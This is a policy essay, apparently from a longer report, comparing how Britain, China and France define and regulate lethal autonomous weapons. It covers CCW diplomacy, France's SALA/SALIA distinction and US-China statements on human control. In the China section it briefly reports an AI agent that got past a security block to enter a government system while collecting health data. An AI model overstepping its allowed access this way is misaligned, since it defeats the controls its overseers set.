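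Without a definition of autonomous weapons, the directive's scope depends on what counts as AI. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, no single definition of AI suits every use. The directive instead describes AI generally as machines that do jobs for which a person would normally need intelligence, particularly machines that learn the job from data. A drone that circles for hours and dives on any radar matching its settings selects and attacks targets without anyone's approval. But it may use only simple signal processing, so a project manager could plausibly argue that it contains no AI. The 2022 policy's requirement for context-appropriate human involvement would still raise the question of human control, but the tests and paperwork of JSP 936 might not apply.

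### Faster adoption, 2025 and 2026

The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made the adoption of AI more urgent. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry concluded from the review that an "urgent and decisive step change" was needed, and it set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI-enabled equipment to the front line. The paper described Britain as well placed to lead the change among NATO's militaries, second only to the United States.

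On 30 June 2025 an MP asked what specific measures the government was taking against the potential harms of autonomous capabilities. The minister's answer, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, was that Britain would keep to its legal obligations and its society's values, was taking part in UN talks on "lethal autonomy", and would comply with the law of war in everything it did. In 2013 a minister would probably have denied that Britain had any such weapons. The 2025 answer was better in that it did not rely on a definition that excluded everything, but it gave the MP no way to find out which weapons were at issue.

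The ministry has also begun to report on how its staff apply JSP 936. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives a first account of the work of the Responsible AI Senior Officers and refers readers to the February 2024 reply to the Lords, which is still the government's fullest public explanation of why it will not define autonomous weapons. The ministry called the report the start of a journey, which suggests that the directive's effect on particular weapons will take longer to appear.

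### Flexibility or evasion

Supporters of the present policy can point out that, for years, Britain's old definition let ministers make a promise that required nothing of them. Without that definition, nobody can exempt a weapon from the rules by calling it merely automated, and the duty to keep people involved applies to weapons that exist. JSP 936 also fits Lubell's argument for rules that apply whatever a weapon is called. Technology is changing quickly enough, too, that a definition based on today's drones could fail to cover future targeting software.

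If the ministry had kept its old definition, its promise not to develop autonomous weapons might by now have begun to restrict it. According to the ministry's 2011 paper, most experts expected artificial intelligence to arrive in between 5 and 15 years, a period that ended in 2026. AI agents can now take a broad instruction and plan the steps to carry it out, which sounds far more like "understanding higher level intent" than anything available in 2011. An official could reply that such agents lack the human grasp of a situation that the ministry had demanded, but the argument would at least have been about machines that exist.

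The charge of evasion fits the 2011 wording poorly, because the ministry wrote that definition to sort out its own vocabulary. It fits the government's conduct in 2017 and 2018 much better. By then campaigners had explained what the definition left out and the ministry had tied the definition to its promise, yet the government kept both without defending the wording. In 2024 the government was still avoiding a commitment, but it said openly that it did not want to give a treaty something to build on.

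The lack of a definition mainly affects people outside the ministry. Parliament cannot expect a meaningful answer if it asks how many autonomous weapons Britain has, or whether the number is growing. Context-appropriate involvement is judged case by case, mostly in private. Outsiders could accept a flexible standard if they could see a list of the weapons it applied to, or a secret list if the standard were firm, but they currently have neither a public list nor a firm standard.

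The Ministry of Defence could keep opposing a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, and keep its view that the right degree of control varies, while telling Parliament each year which British weapons "identify, select and attack targets" and who sets the limits on each. That phrase has been in its policy since 2022.

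## China: a definition with five conditions

In April 2018, while the British government was still defending its old definition, which required one ability that no machine had, China gave the expert group in Geneva a definition with five conditions. Existing weapons meet several of them, but a weapon has to meet all five to count. China first used the five conditions to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, but since 2022 it has used them to describe only the ones it thinks states should ban.

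### The 2018 list

In December 2016, before it had a definition of autonomous weapons, China backed a legally binding protocol on them and urged states to agree on what they were (*position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, 2016). Its reason was "to fill the legal gap", as quoted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The model was the existing CCW protocol on blinding lasers.

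Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at a Washington research institute, also quotes the paper of April 2018, in which China gave lethal autonomous weapons these characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
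- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

An article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, excerpted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, calls this a "somewhat narrow definition", which understates how narrow it is. Suppose a company builds a drone that flies over a town with nobody in control, kills whoever it sees and gets better at killing as it goes. The drone meets the definition. If the company then adds a radio command that makes the drone crash, it no longer does, because there is now a way to terminate it, even if nobody watches the drone or ever sends the command. Kania noted that the definition also excludes any system with a failsafe that shuts it down when it malfunctions.

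It is unclear whether the ability to send a drone a stop command still counts if the enemy jams its radio. On one reading, the drone meets the definition once the radio is jammed. On another, it stays outside the definition because it was built with a receiver.

The autonomy condition is almost as easy to avoid. It requires human control to be absent for the "entire process", so a weapon falls outside the definition if a person approves one step of an attack, even if software does the rest. Several governments have since rejected this kind of test, arguing in replies summarised in the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) that human input should not count if it makes no material difference to how the weapon selects or engages targets. The condition also depends on when the task begins. If it begins with the order to launch, no weapon could qualify, since somebody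 gives the order.

A simple landmine meets the first four conditions: it can kill, acts without human control, cannot be stopped remotely and explodes under whoever steps on it. It falls outside the definition only because it cannot learn, as the last condition requires.

The kind of learning China described in 2018 sounds less remote now than it did then. In October 2026 the state broadcaster's CCTV News report *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) described an OpenAI agent that met a security block while collecting Australian health data, worked out its own plan and got into a government system. The agent was office software and had not necessarily learned anything in the field, but people plainly had not expected what it did. Even so, better AI would not by itself bring weapons into China's category. A weapon that often surprised its makers would still fall outside it if it could be switched off or could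 tell a tank from a bus.

In the American directive, by contrast, a weapon that an operator can stop still counts as autonomous.

### What a ban would add

A weapon that kills regardless of the target breaks the rule of distinction every time it is used as intended, and the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Any weapon that met all five conditions would therefore already be illegal to use. This is in tension with China's 2016 argument, since a treaty limited to such weapons would fill no gap in the law on using them.

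China's 2018 paper was less ambitious about law. According to Kania, it did not repeat the country's support for a binding protocol. It called for full consideration of how general legal norms apply, and asked countries to exercise precaution and refrain from "any indiscriminate use against civilians", as all states are already obliged to do.

Governments can argue for years about whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and a treaty that named a type of machine would still shorten the argument. It could also forbid states to build or sell the machine before anyone had used it. However, the model China chose, the blinding laser protocol, bars states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently but doesn't ban developing them. The protocol also settled a disagreement among governments over whether existing law covered those lasers, whereas nobody has argued that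 a weapon meeting China's five conditions would be lawful.

### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed this the same day. Its list of countries calling for a ban grew from 22 to 26 that week, and China was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list.

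Kania reports that when the campaign asked how far the ban would go, the delegation stressed that it was limited to use, so states could still design, test, produce and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a forthcoming competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms.

Despite the timing, the competition would have been consistent even with a ban on development under China's definition, since nothing suggests that the swarms would have met the five conditions. The main problem is that China and the campaign used the same words for different weapons. If China meant the weapons in its own paper, the ban it wanted would have allowed nearly everything that Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, wanted to ban, and the campaign's count of 26 combined two different demands.

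China offered less than Britain, which had promised not to develop the hypothetical weapon in its own definition. China was willing to ban only the use of a weapon that was unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to change itself, so every state could still have stockpiled it.

### Military AI, 2021

China's next major text, a position paper on regulating military uses of AI, covered more than autonomous weapons. China submitted it to the CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021. CGTN (2021), the state-run international broadcaster, quoted China's concern about the "long-term impacts and potential risks" of military AI for strategic security, governance and ethics. According to China Daily, the paper called on all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" in developing and using military AI.

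A duty to be prudent applies to every system, including software that recommends targets but never fires. In this it resembles the British approach, which regulates military AI without first deciding which weapons are autonomous. The phrase is much vaguer than the five conditions, but it has outlasted them.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons, 2022

China returned to the subject of autonomous weapons in 2022 with its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which the UN published only in English. China proposed dividing these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The five conditions now described the unacceptable group.

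Under China's 2018 definition, a weapon that failed any of the five conditions was not a lethal autonomous weapon and so was outside the discussion. By 2022 China accepted that a weapon could be autonomous, under human control and in need of regulation. The set of weapons it would ban had changed little, but it was willing to discuss a much wider range.

| Subject | Unacceptable, if all of these hold | Acceptable |
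|---|---|---|
| Force | Lethal payload and the means to deliver it | Not specified |
| Human role | No intervention or control during the whole task | High autonomy allowed, but "always under human control" |
| Stopping | Impossible once the operation has started | People can suspend it at any time |
| Targets | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Complies with distinction, proportionality and precaution |
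| Behaviour | Learns and expands beyond human expectations | Secure, credible, reliable and manageable |
| Consequence | An international ban | Measures that each country chooses |

China made clear that every condition has to hold by proposing a ban on systems with "all of the five". Elsewhere it wrote that the characteristics should "include but not limited to" the five. Read with the rest, this more naturally means that states could add a sixth condition, which would make the banned group even smaller. It could also mean that other dangerous features could make a weapon unacceptable.

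Small changes in the English wording have the same tendency. The 2018 text required that there be no way to terminate "the device", while the 2022 text required that there be no way to terminate "the operation". A drone whose operator can call off its attack but cannot bring it down would meet the 2018 condition but not the 2022 one. Probably no one in Beijing intended this difference.

The main weakness of the scheme is that some weapons fit neither column of the table. A drone that searches for radars with its radio switched off does not count as unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Taken literally, the criteria do not make it acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it "at any time". The same is true of many homing missiles that take no orders after launch, if China counts them as autonomous. The paper has no rule for such weapons.

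The gap between banned and "acceptable" weapons can be read in two ways. If "acceptable" means everything that is not banned, then every permitted weapon must allow suspension at any time, and China's proposal is stricter than current American or British policy. If "acceptable" describes only the weapons that happen to have the qualities China listed, the ones in between are unregulated. China left the choice to governments, writing that countries should decide on their own specific measures and how to implement them according to their "national situation". An army that wanted the radar-hunting drone could easily choose the second reading.

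The paper also uses "autonomy" in two senses. In the section on definitions, autonomy comes in degrees and helps a weapon carry out missions that people assign to it. In the list of conditions, it means the total absence of human control. The first sense is close to how engineers use the word, and only the second leads to a ban.

China is equally inconsistent about targeting software. It described the "killing chain" as observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that autonomy outside this chain raises no humanitarian concern. Its example was a drone that gathers intelligence, but gathering intelligence is observation, which China had placed inside the chain. On the narrow reading, software that only finds and ranks targets would be outside the discussion, as it is outside the American directive. China also wanted the expert group to focus on platforms with a lethal payload,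 which supports the narrow reading.

Other parts of the 2022 paper went further than China's position in 2018, when it insisted that nothing should be prejudged that "may impede the development of AI technology". In the paper, China wrote that countries need to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". It also wanted human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life and systematic training for the people who develop and use it. The British ministry relies on a similar idea of control throughout a system's life. Self-restraint is voluntary, and China did not say what a country should refrain from.

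China asked the group to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. The United States uses the same distinctions to decide which weapons can skip senior review. The paper has no conclusion about what should follow from these distinctions. China could treat anti-personnel weapons more strictly, but the paper does not propose such a rule.

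Seven European states, including France, also wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. They would have banned those "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The group saw states converging on this two-track approach but still disagreeing about what belongs on each track. The European test is also hard to meet, but it doesn't require a weapon to be indiscriminate or able to learn.

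### When "conditions are ripe"

China's support for a treaty has become more conditional. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* recorded that in November 2023 the Chinese delegation said it would support a legal instrument once "conditions are ripe" and states share an understanding of issues such as the definition. A 2016 Chinese paper had urged agreement on a definition and supported a protocol, but it less explicitly made the protocol depend on the definition.

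The condition is hard to meet in a forum that works by consensus, because any government that dislikes a treaty can block it by disagreeing about the definition. China is well placed to do this, since its definition is the narrowest under discussion. The British government used a similar argument in 2018 when it declined to change its own definition until states in Geneva had agreed on one. Several states told the UN in 2024 that negotiations could begin without an exact definition. In December 2025 the Geneva draft, CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), still allowed for later changes to its description of the weapons and for the exclusion of certain types.

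China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, does not mention the five conditions, the division into acceptable and unacceptable weapons, or a ban. China called the CCW the most appropriate forum, supported the expert group in continuing its discussions "in accordance with its mandate", and wanted substantive progress as soon as possible. It listed its position papers on military AI and on AI ethics as its contributions, but not the 2022 paper. Its stated rule for military AI was that countries should comply with the law and strive to minimise collateral casualties.

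The lack of a definition in the paper does not mean that China has withdrawn its earlier one. The paper is short and also deals at length with mine clearance, so it was perhaps not the place for a definition. On the same date as the paper, the government published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a policy document with a chapter called "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields".

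### "Always under human control"

Chinese and American leaders have discussed human control of military technology since 2024, and the two governments' accounts do not match well.

When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they confirmed, according to CCTV's Chinese summary, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that military AI should be developed with an attitude that is 慎重负责, "prudent and responsible". In the summary, human control applies only to nuclear weapons. Other military AI, including a drone that picks its own targets, is covered by the softer phrase, which comes from the papers of 2021 and 2022.

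The two governments were already discussing AI in general by then. They had agreed on a dialogue after a summit in San Francisco in 2023, and its first session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, covered AI's risks and global governance, CCTV reported. They again agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House that September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said there that "AI must be kept under human control", China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

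The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The state news agency attributes the remark to Xi, does not present it as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

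The American account, given a day later by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was about war. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he described it differently, saying that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

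These are three different rules. The version about any military decision would, if enforced, end the automatic modes of the guns and missiles that protect American ships. The version about launching a major operation would restrict almost nothing, because a person always gives the order to start a war. Under this version, a drone sent into a battle that a general had ordered could choose every target itself. Xinhua's account of the talks includes none of the three rules and reports no agreement on military AI.

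The two sides used different names for the technology. Bessent called it "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The White House had said in September that both leaders agreed to use that term, CBS News reported, but the Chinese accounts of both meetings use "AI".

China's 2022 working paper described an acceptable autonomous weapon as one "always under human control", and explained that people must be able to suspend the weapon at any time and that it must comply with the law of war. If Xi had used the phrase with that meaning in his talks with Trump, it would have been a serious proposal about weapons. The Shenzhen account, however, applies the phrase to all AI and does not explain it.

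### What the armed forces call an AI weapon

China's military had its own definition years before its diplomats did. A 2011 entry in the military's dictionary of terms, translated by Kania, describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". Such a weapon often includes systems for collecting information, assisting decisions and carrying out the mission.

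No weapon that works as the dictionary describes could meet all five conditions on the diplomatic list, however little control people had over it, because a weapon that can distinguish enemy targets does not kill regardless of targets. The dictionary also counts software that assists decisions as part of the weapon, while the 2022 paper tends to leave such software out.

The comparison is limited because the dictionary entry is old, as Kania points out, and the two texts have different purposes. The entry is also about AI weapons, and Kania's translation uses the word "automatically". In 2022, China asked the Geneva group to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, so an official could say that the dictionary describes automatic weapons.

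Kania found that the armed forces were working on swarms, electronic warfare that adapts to the enemy, and AI to support commanders' decisions. She still thought they were unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Chinese command culture prizes centralised control, and officers who hesitate to give subordinates much discretion are unlikely to give a machine more. The Communist Party also expects the military to keep it in power, so unpredictable software is a political as well as a tactical risk. One Chinese chatbot, for example, went offline after answering "No" when someone asked if it loved the party. Kania thought the Chinese military was more comfortable than others with having a person supervise a weapon without directly controlling it.

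This is a reasonable inference from how the institution works, but it dates from 2018 and rests on little public evidence: a dictionary entry, the announcement of a competition and general knowledge of the command system. China is not known to have published any counterpart to the American directive. That directive names the three officials who must approve an American autonomous weapon, but outsiders don't know whether anyone must approve a Chinese one, or whether the Chinese armed forces have ever used the categories that the diplomats presented in Geneva.

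### Why the list looks as it does

Caution about law and technology is the most generous explanation for China's definition, but it doesn't explain why a weapon must have all five features at once. China called the definition "the key" to any practical control, and warned that because the technology has civilian uses, a wide discussion would produce more disagreement and fewer results. It has sometimes accepted limits on its own weapons, and in its 2017 AI plan it promised more international cooperation on law. Such caution can explain starting with the worst weapons, but a cautious drafter could have proposed to ban any weapon that nobody can stop, which is also a narrow rule.

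China's wish to keep its options open explains the five conditions much better. They exempt every weapon Chinese forces are known to be working on. The ban China proposed in 2018 did not cover development, and its 2022 paper left regulation to each government. Kania also interprets the papers' ambiguity as a way to preserve flexibility. The same explanation would fit British policy after 2017 and much of American policy, so it does not make China unusual.

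Kania also suggests that China may want to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about killer robots. Chinese military thinking includes "legal warfare", the use of law to restrict opponents and deny them legitimacy, and in cyberspace China has denounced American conduct while building offensive forces of its own. The CCTV report of October 2026 fits this pattern, as its passage on military AI is entirely about American behaviour, including an incident in which a chatbot's error about a merchant ship's cargo nearly led American forces to board it. But a ban on weapons that meet all five conditions would not restrict the Pentagon, as no American weapon meets them. The only pressure would come from headlines saying that China supports a ban and America does not, and China has done little to keep that in the news since 2023.

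A milder version seems more likely. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, an Indian commentary on the 2021 paper, concludes that Beijing wants to project itself as a responsible international player. Calling for a ban serves that purpose, and because no weapon meets China's definition, the ban would not restrict China's own weapons. The published texts can't show whether China's first aim was to look responsible or to keep its weapons unrestricted.

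In 2022, China wrote that for an autonomous weapon to be acceptable, people must be able to suspend it at any time. If states applied that requirement to every weapon that selects its own targets, the radar-hunting drone could be used only with a communications link that survives jamming. China's November 2025 paper did not propose the requirement as a rule.

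## France: fully and partially autonomous weapons

France, like China, now divides autonomous weapons into those that states should ban and those they should regulate. In 2016, when China was backing a binding protocol, France thought a ban premature. By 2024 France was proposing a ban, mainly on weapons that its diplomats had earlier called militarily useless.

### Starting the talks

France brought the subject to the CCW. Before chairing the treaty's annual meeting in 2013, French disarmament ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel held a seminar to find out whether other governments wanted to discuss autonomous weapons. Officials from more than 20 countries came, including China, Germany and India, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). On 11 November he proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts. Four days later the member states approved it and added a day, as Reaching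 Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) records.

Simon-Michel also chaired the meeting, in May 2014. Under the mandate, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he was to report on the meeting "under his own responsibility", so governments did not have to agree on the wording. That suited a first discussion in a forum that works by consensus. The mandate's subject was "emerging technologies", which directed the talks towards future weapons rather than those already in service.

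### A weapon with no link to its commanders

France set out its own definition in a 2016 paper. Kayser and Denk (2017) quote it at length in *Keeping Control*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace group PAX. A lethal autonomous weapon, as France described it, would have these features:

- People do not supervise it at all, and it has no communication or control link with the military chain of command.
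- It can move, and it adapts to its surroundings on land, at sea or in the air.
- It chooses targets and fires without any person intervening or approving.
- It can select a target independently of the criteria that its programmers set, and would most likely teach itself.

France expressly excluded remotely operated weapons, supervised weapons and existing automatic ones. The four features also exclude many other weapons. They exclude a drone that hunts for radars if it can receive even one message from its base, because it is then linked to the chain of command. They exclude a gun fixed to a border fence that fires by itself at anyone who approaches, because it cannot move, and a munition that circles until it finds something matching its settings, because it uses its programmers' criteria. All three would be autonomous weapons under the American directive.

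The paper also described the weapon as choosing its targets "in full compliance with IHL requirements", meaning the law of armed conflict. Taken literally, this contradicts the Chinese definition of 2018, in which the weapon kills regardless of the target.

France did not want to ban the weapon it had described. Jeangène Vilmer (2016), a French scholar who attended the Geneva meeting that April, reports its reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*. France argued that such weapons were not unlawful in themselves, and that in some circumstances they might comply with the law better than people do. It also argued that no army would want them, because commanders need to know what is happening and control their forces, and an unpredictable weapon would be "militarily useless".

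France would have lost nothing from a ban if the weapon was useless, so it most likely refused one because the ban might have extended to weapons it did want. Jeangène Vilmer warned that without a precise definition, states risked confusing future weapons with existing ones.

France also rejected "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners had proposed. It found the phrase vague and argued that a weapon under such control would not be autonomous, since France defined autonomy as the absence of any link with people. Campaigners were asking about weapons that choose their own targets, and people can have varying degrees of control over those.

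### A declaration instead of a treaty

In November 2017, at the first formal meeting of the expert group in Geneva, France and Germany proposed a political declaration that would not be legally binding, other voluntary measures, and a committee of technical experts to follow the technology. Many European states supported the idea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017). Some supporters of a ban were willing to accept a declaration as an interim step if it clearly led to binding rules soon.

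*Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a commentary from the European foreign-policy institute ECFR, explains that Germany's stance was partly due to its wish for a joint position with France, which would not support a full ban. It describes the outcome as "aimed at pleasing everyone". Campaigners criticised Germany for deferring to a reluctant France.

President Emmanuel Macron sounded stricter than his diplomats. Asked in 2018 about machines that decide to kill, he said he was "dead against that". He said a machine could prepare everything and reduce uncertainty, but "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision", because somebody has to be responsible. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted his answer in a letter to France that April and also asked about a programme in which the French companies Dassault and Thales were working on AI for combat aircraft.

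Macron's test would rule out far more weapons than the 2016 definition. The circling munition fails it unless the decision to launch counts as the "go". Macron did not say whether it does, and the French position has been unclear on this point ever since.

His ministers used language that allowed either reading. In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that "Terminator" would not parade down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), a parliamentary committee record. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) gives a fuller version, which it dates to May 2021. France, Parly said, "refuses to entrust the decision of life or death to a machine". Taken alone, this would rule out the circling munition, but she was speaking of a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes any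 human control, so her statement still allows it.

On 26 September 2019 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch called it a step towards an inevitable treaty and urged the ministers to start negotiating one. The declaration aimed for a "normative framework", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) asked whether that meant a treaty or more informal guidelines.

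### The 2021 ethics opinion

In January 2020 Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an independent body that advises the armed forces ministry, for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2020, before the committee gave its opinion, two parliamentary rapporteurs, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, defined them as weapons that choose and engage a target on their own, without human intervention, in a changing environment. This definition is close to the American one and would include weapons already in service. Even so, according to the contents page published by the Assemblée nationale, their report found that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the forces, but that more autonomous weapons would certainly appear soon.

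The rapporteurs also claimed that campaigners favoured a definition broad enough to include the remotely piloted drones France was flying over the Sahel. That was unfair, at least to Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 report put weapons that fire only on human command in a separate class.

The committee's opinion, published on 29 April 2021, divided lethal weapons in which computers make some decisions into two classes, whose names have become standard terms in France. SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*) are lethal autonomous weapons. SALIA (*systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*) are lethal weapons that include some autonomy, and the official English version calls them "partially autonomous".

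According to the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), two features put a weapon on the forbidden side:

- Its makers have programmed it so that it can change its own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework.
- It can compute decisions to act without any assessment of the situation by a human commander.

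A SALIA may identify, classify, intercept and engage targets, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks, with conditions and limits in time and space. It must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting.

The committee rejected SALA because they would break the chain of command and there was no assurance that they would obey the law of war. It also argued that, under the constitution, the president and government must remain free to decide how to use the armed forces, and that soldiers' honour and dignity were at stake. It wanted France to refuse to make, export or use SALA. It accepted continued research, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against SALA used by others.

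This was firmer than France's position in 2016, when it declined to treat full autonomy as contrary to the law. France's definition had also shifted its main focus, from a missing connection between the weapon and its commanders in the 2016 paper to software that departs from the mission its commanders set. France had already moved toward the later definition in Geneva in August 2019, when it described the weapons as able to define or alter "the framework of their mission" without human validation.

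### The conditions for partial autonomy

The committee accepted SALIA because it thought French forces would need them. Missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound leave little time to react, and a swarm of small drones may present more targets than people can handle. The committee also saw a danger that soldiers may come to trust the machine blindly, and that it may be hard to find out who was responsible for an accident. It gave the example of a Phalanx gun destroying a friendly aircraft, where the fault could lie with the sailor who switched it on, the officer who chose to use it there, or the people who designed it.

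The conditions, which the committee called the "5 Cs", are:

- command, meaning an unbroken chain of responsibility;
- risk control, including technical and operational validation and feedback from use;
- compliance, meaning legal checks throughout a weapon's life;
- competence, meaning training for everyone from operators to strategic leaders;
- confidence, meaning formal qualification of the critical automated functions and national control over hardware and software.

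Under the opinion's 25 guidelines, commanders should set the target, the limits in time and space, and the rules of engagement for each mission. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress. A SALIA may not give another SALIA a mission outside the original framework without approval, which would limit how far a swarm could redirect itself. A SALIA may learn during a mission under conditions that the ministry should specify, though the committee suggested keeping machine learning offline.

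The Defence Ethics Committee's conditions did not require a person to approve each target. In its questions for legal reviewers, the committee asked whether a proposed system should be able to open fire on enemies or enemy systems without human intervention, and left the answer to each project. Macron's human "go" therefore became a commander's decision to send the weapon out within a framework. The committee also did not insist that people be able to stop every weapon. It asked for emergency deactivation "if necessary" and listed self-destruction after a loss of contact as one of several possible safeguards.

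Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the committee, named existing weapons that could count as partially autonomous (SALIA). They include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which both circle before attacking, the American Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb, and the drone warship Sea Hunter. He classed mines and some air-defence systems as automated weapons, a third category, because they always react in the same way to the same stimulus. The special conditions do not apply to automated weapons. Phalanx might also be an automated weapon, but the committee used it to illustrate the risks of SALIA.

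### "Semi-autonomous" in French and American

France and the United States use "semi-autonomous" for different weapons, so the French opinion has less bearing on existing weapons than an American reader might assume. In American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, whose definitions the committee reprinted, uses the term for a system that carries out its tasks, including designating and engaging targets, without human intervention, under a program that only people can change.

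A drone that searches an area and attacks any radar it finds is autonomous under the US definition but can be partially autonomous under the French one. For a system to count as partially autonomous, France requires strict limits in time and space for each mission, and a mobile system must have a link through which commanders can change or halt the mission. However, the link may be deliberately turned off for stealth until the mission is complete. China's 2022 text on acceptable weapons would not seem to allow that, because it called for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

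The committee acknowledged that the ICRC would call some of these semi-autonomous systems autonomous. It described the difference as "significant" for classifying certain weapons already in service, but did not name those weapons.

### Where the two classes leave a gap

A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model, with fixed rules and no limit on how long or how far it may search, would fit neither definition. It would not be a SALA because it never rewrites its rules, and it would not be a SALIA because that definition requires limits and safeguards. The committee held that the dividing line must rest on technical or organisational safeguards as well as on proper use, so it probably meant to forbid such a drone, but the definition of a SALA, the forbidden class, does not do so by itself.

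The idea of a machine changing its own rules raises another difficulty. The committee insisted that autonomy depends on software whose rules are written by people, including any rule that lets it disregard the others. It cited experts who consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its weapon only ever chooses between behaviours that its engineers permitted.

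The committee did not rule out exceptional cases in which going beyond a weapon's specifications would bring an operational advantage and be acceptable to commanders. The guidelines require the chain of command to explicitly validate any new framework, even in an emergency, so commanders, not the weapon, decide on any exception. This means the limits of a mission can change while it is under way.

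The ministry initially adopted the prohibition and put off responding to the rest of the opinion. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that the ministry would study the opinion carefully before giving its views on how to use such systems. Meanwhile, the ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the initial framework.

### From a French distinction to a European one

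France presented the distinction in Geneva five months later. Its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) defines fully autonomous lethal weapons as those that act without any human supervision by setting their own objectives or by changing their program or mission without human validation. It proposes that states commit not to develop, acquire or use these weapons, and that they regulate partially autonomous ones through national measures.

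France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) added production and deployment to the activities states would give up. For permitted weapons, it required limits in time and space, human approval of any substantial change to the mission, and the ability to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". This exception would exempt many homing missiles from the deactivation requirement, as well as a drone designed without a receiver, unless a legal reviewer objected that fitting one was feasible.

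Kayser and Denk show that the Netherlands had already separated two classes of weapons by 2017, before France did. It defined autonomous weapons as those that attack targets matching preset characteristics after a human decides to deploy them, and fully autonomous weapons as those that would write their own rules and escape human control. The Dutch government put the Israeli Harpy in the first class. In 2022 the Netherlands submitted a joint working paper with France, Germany, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway submitted another in March 2024.

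France annexed the 2024 text to its reply to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024). The seven states define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. In 2016, France had reserved the term for machines with no human contact at all. The term now covers much of what the American directive covers, and fully autonomous weapons are only a subclass.

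| French text | What "lethal autonomous weapon" means | What France wanted |
|---|---|---|
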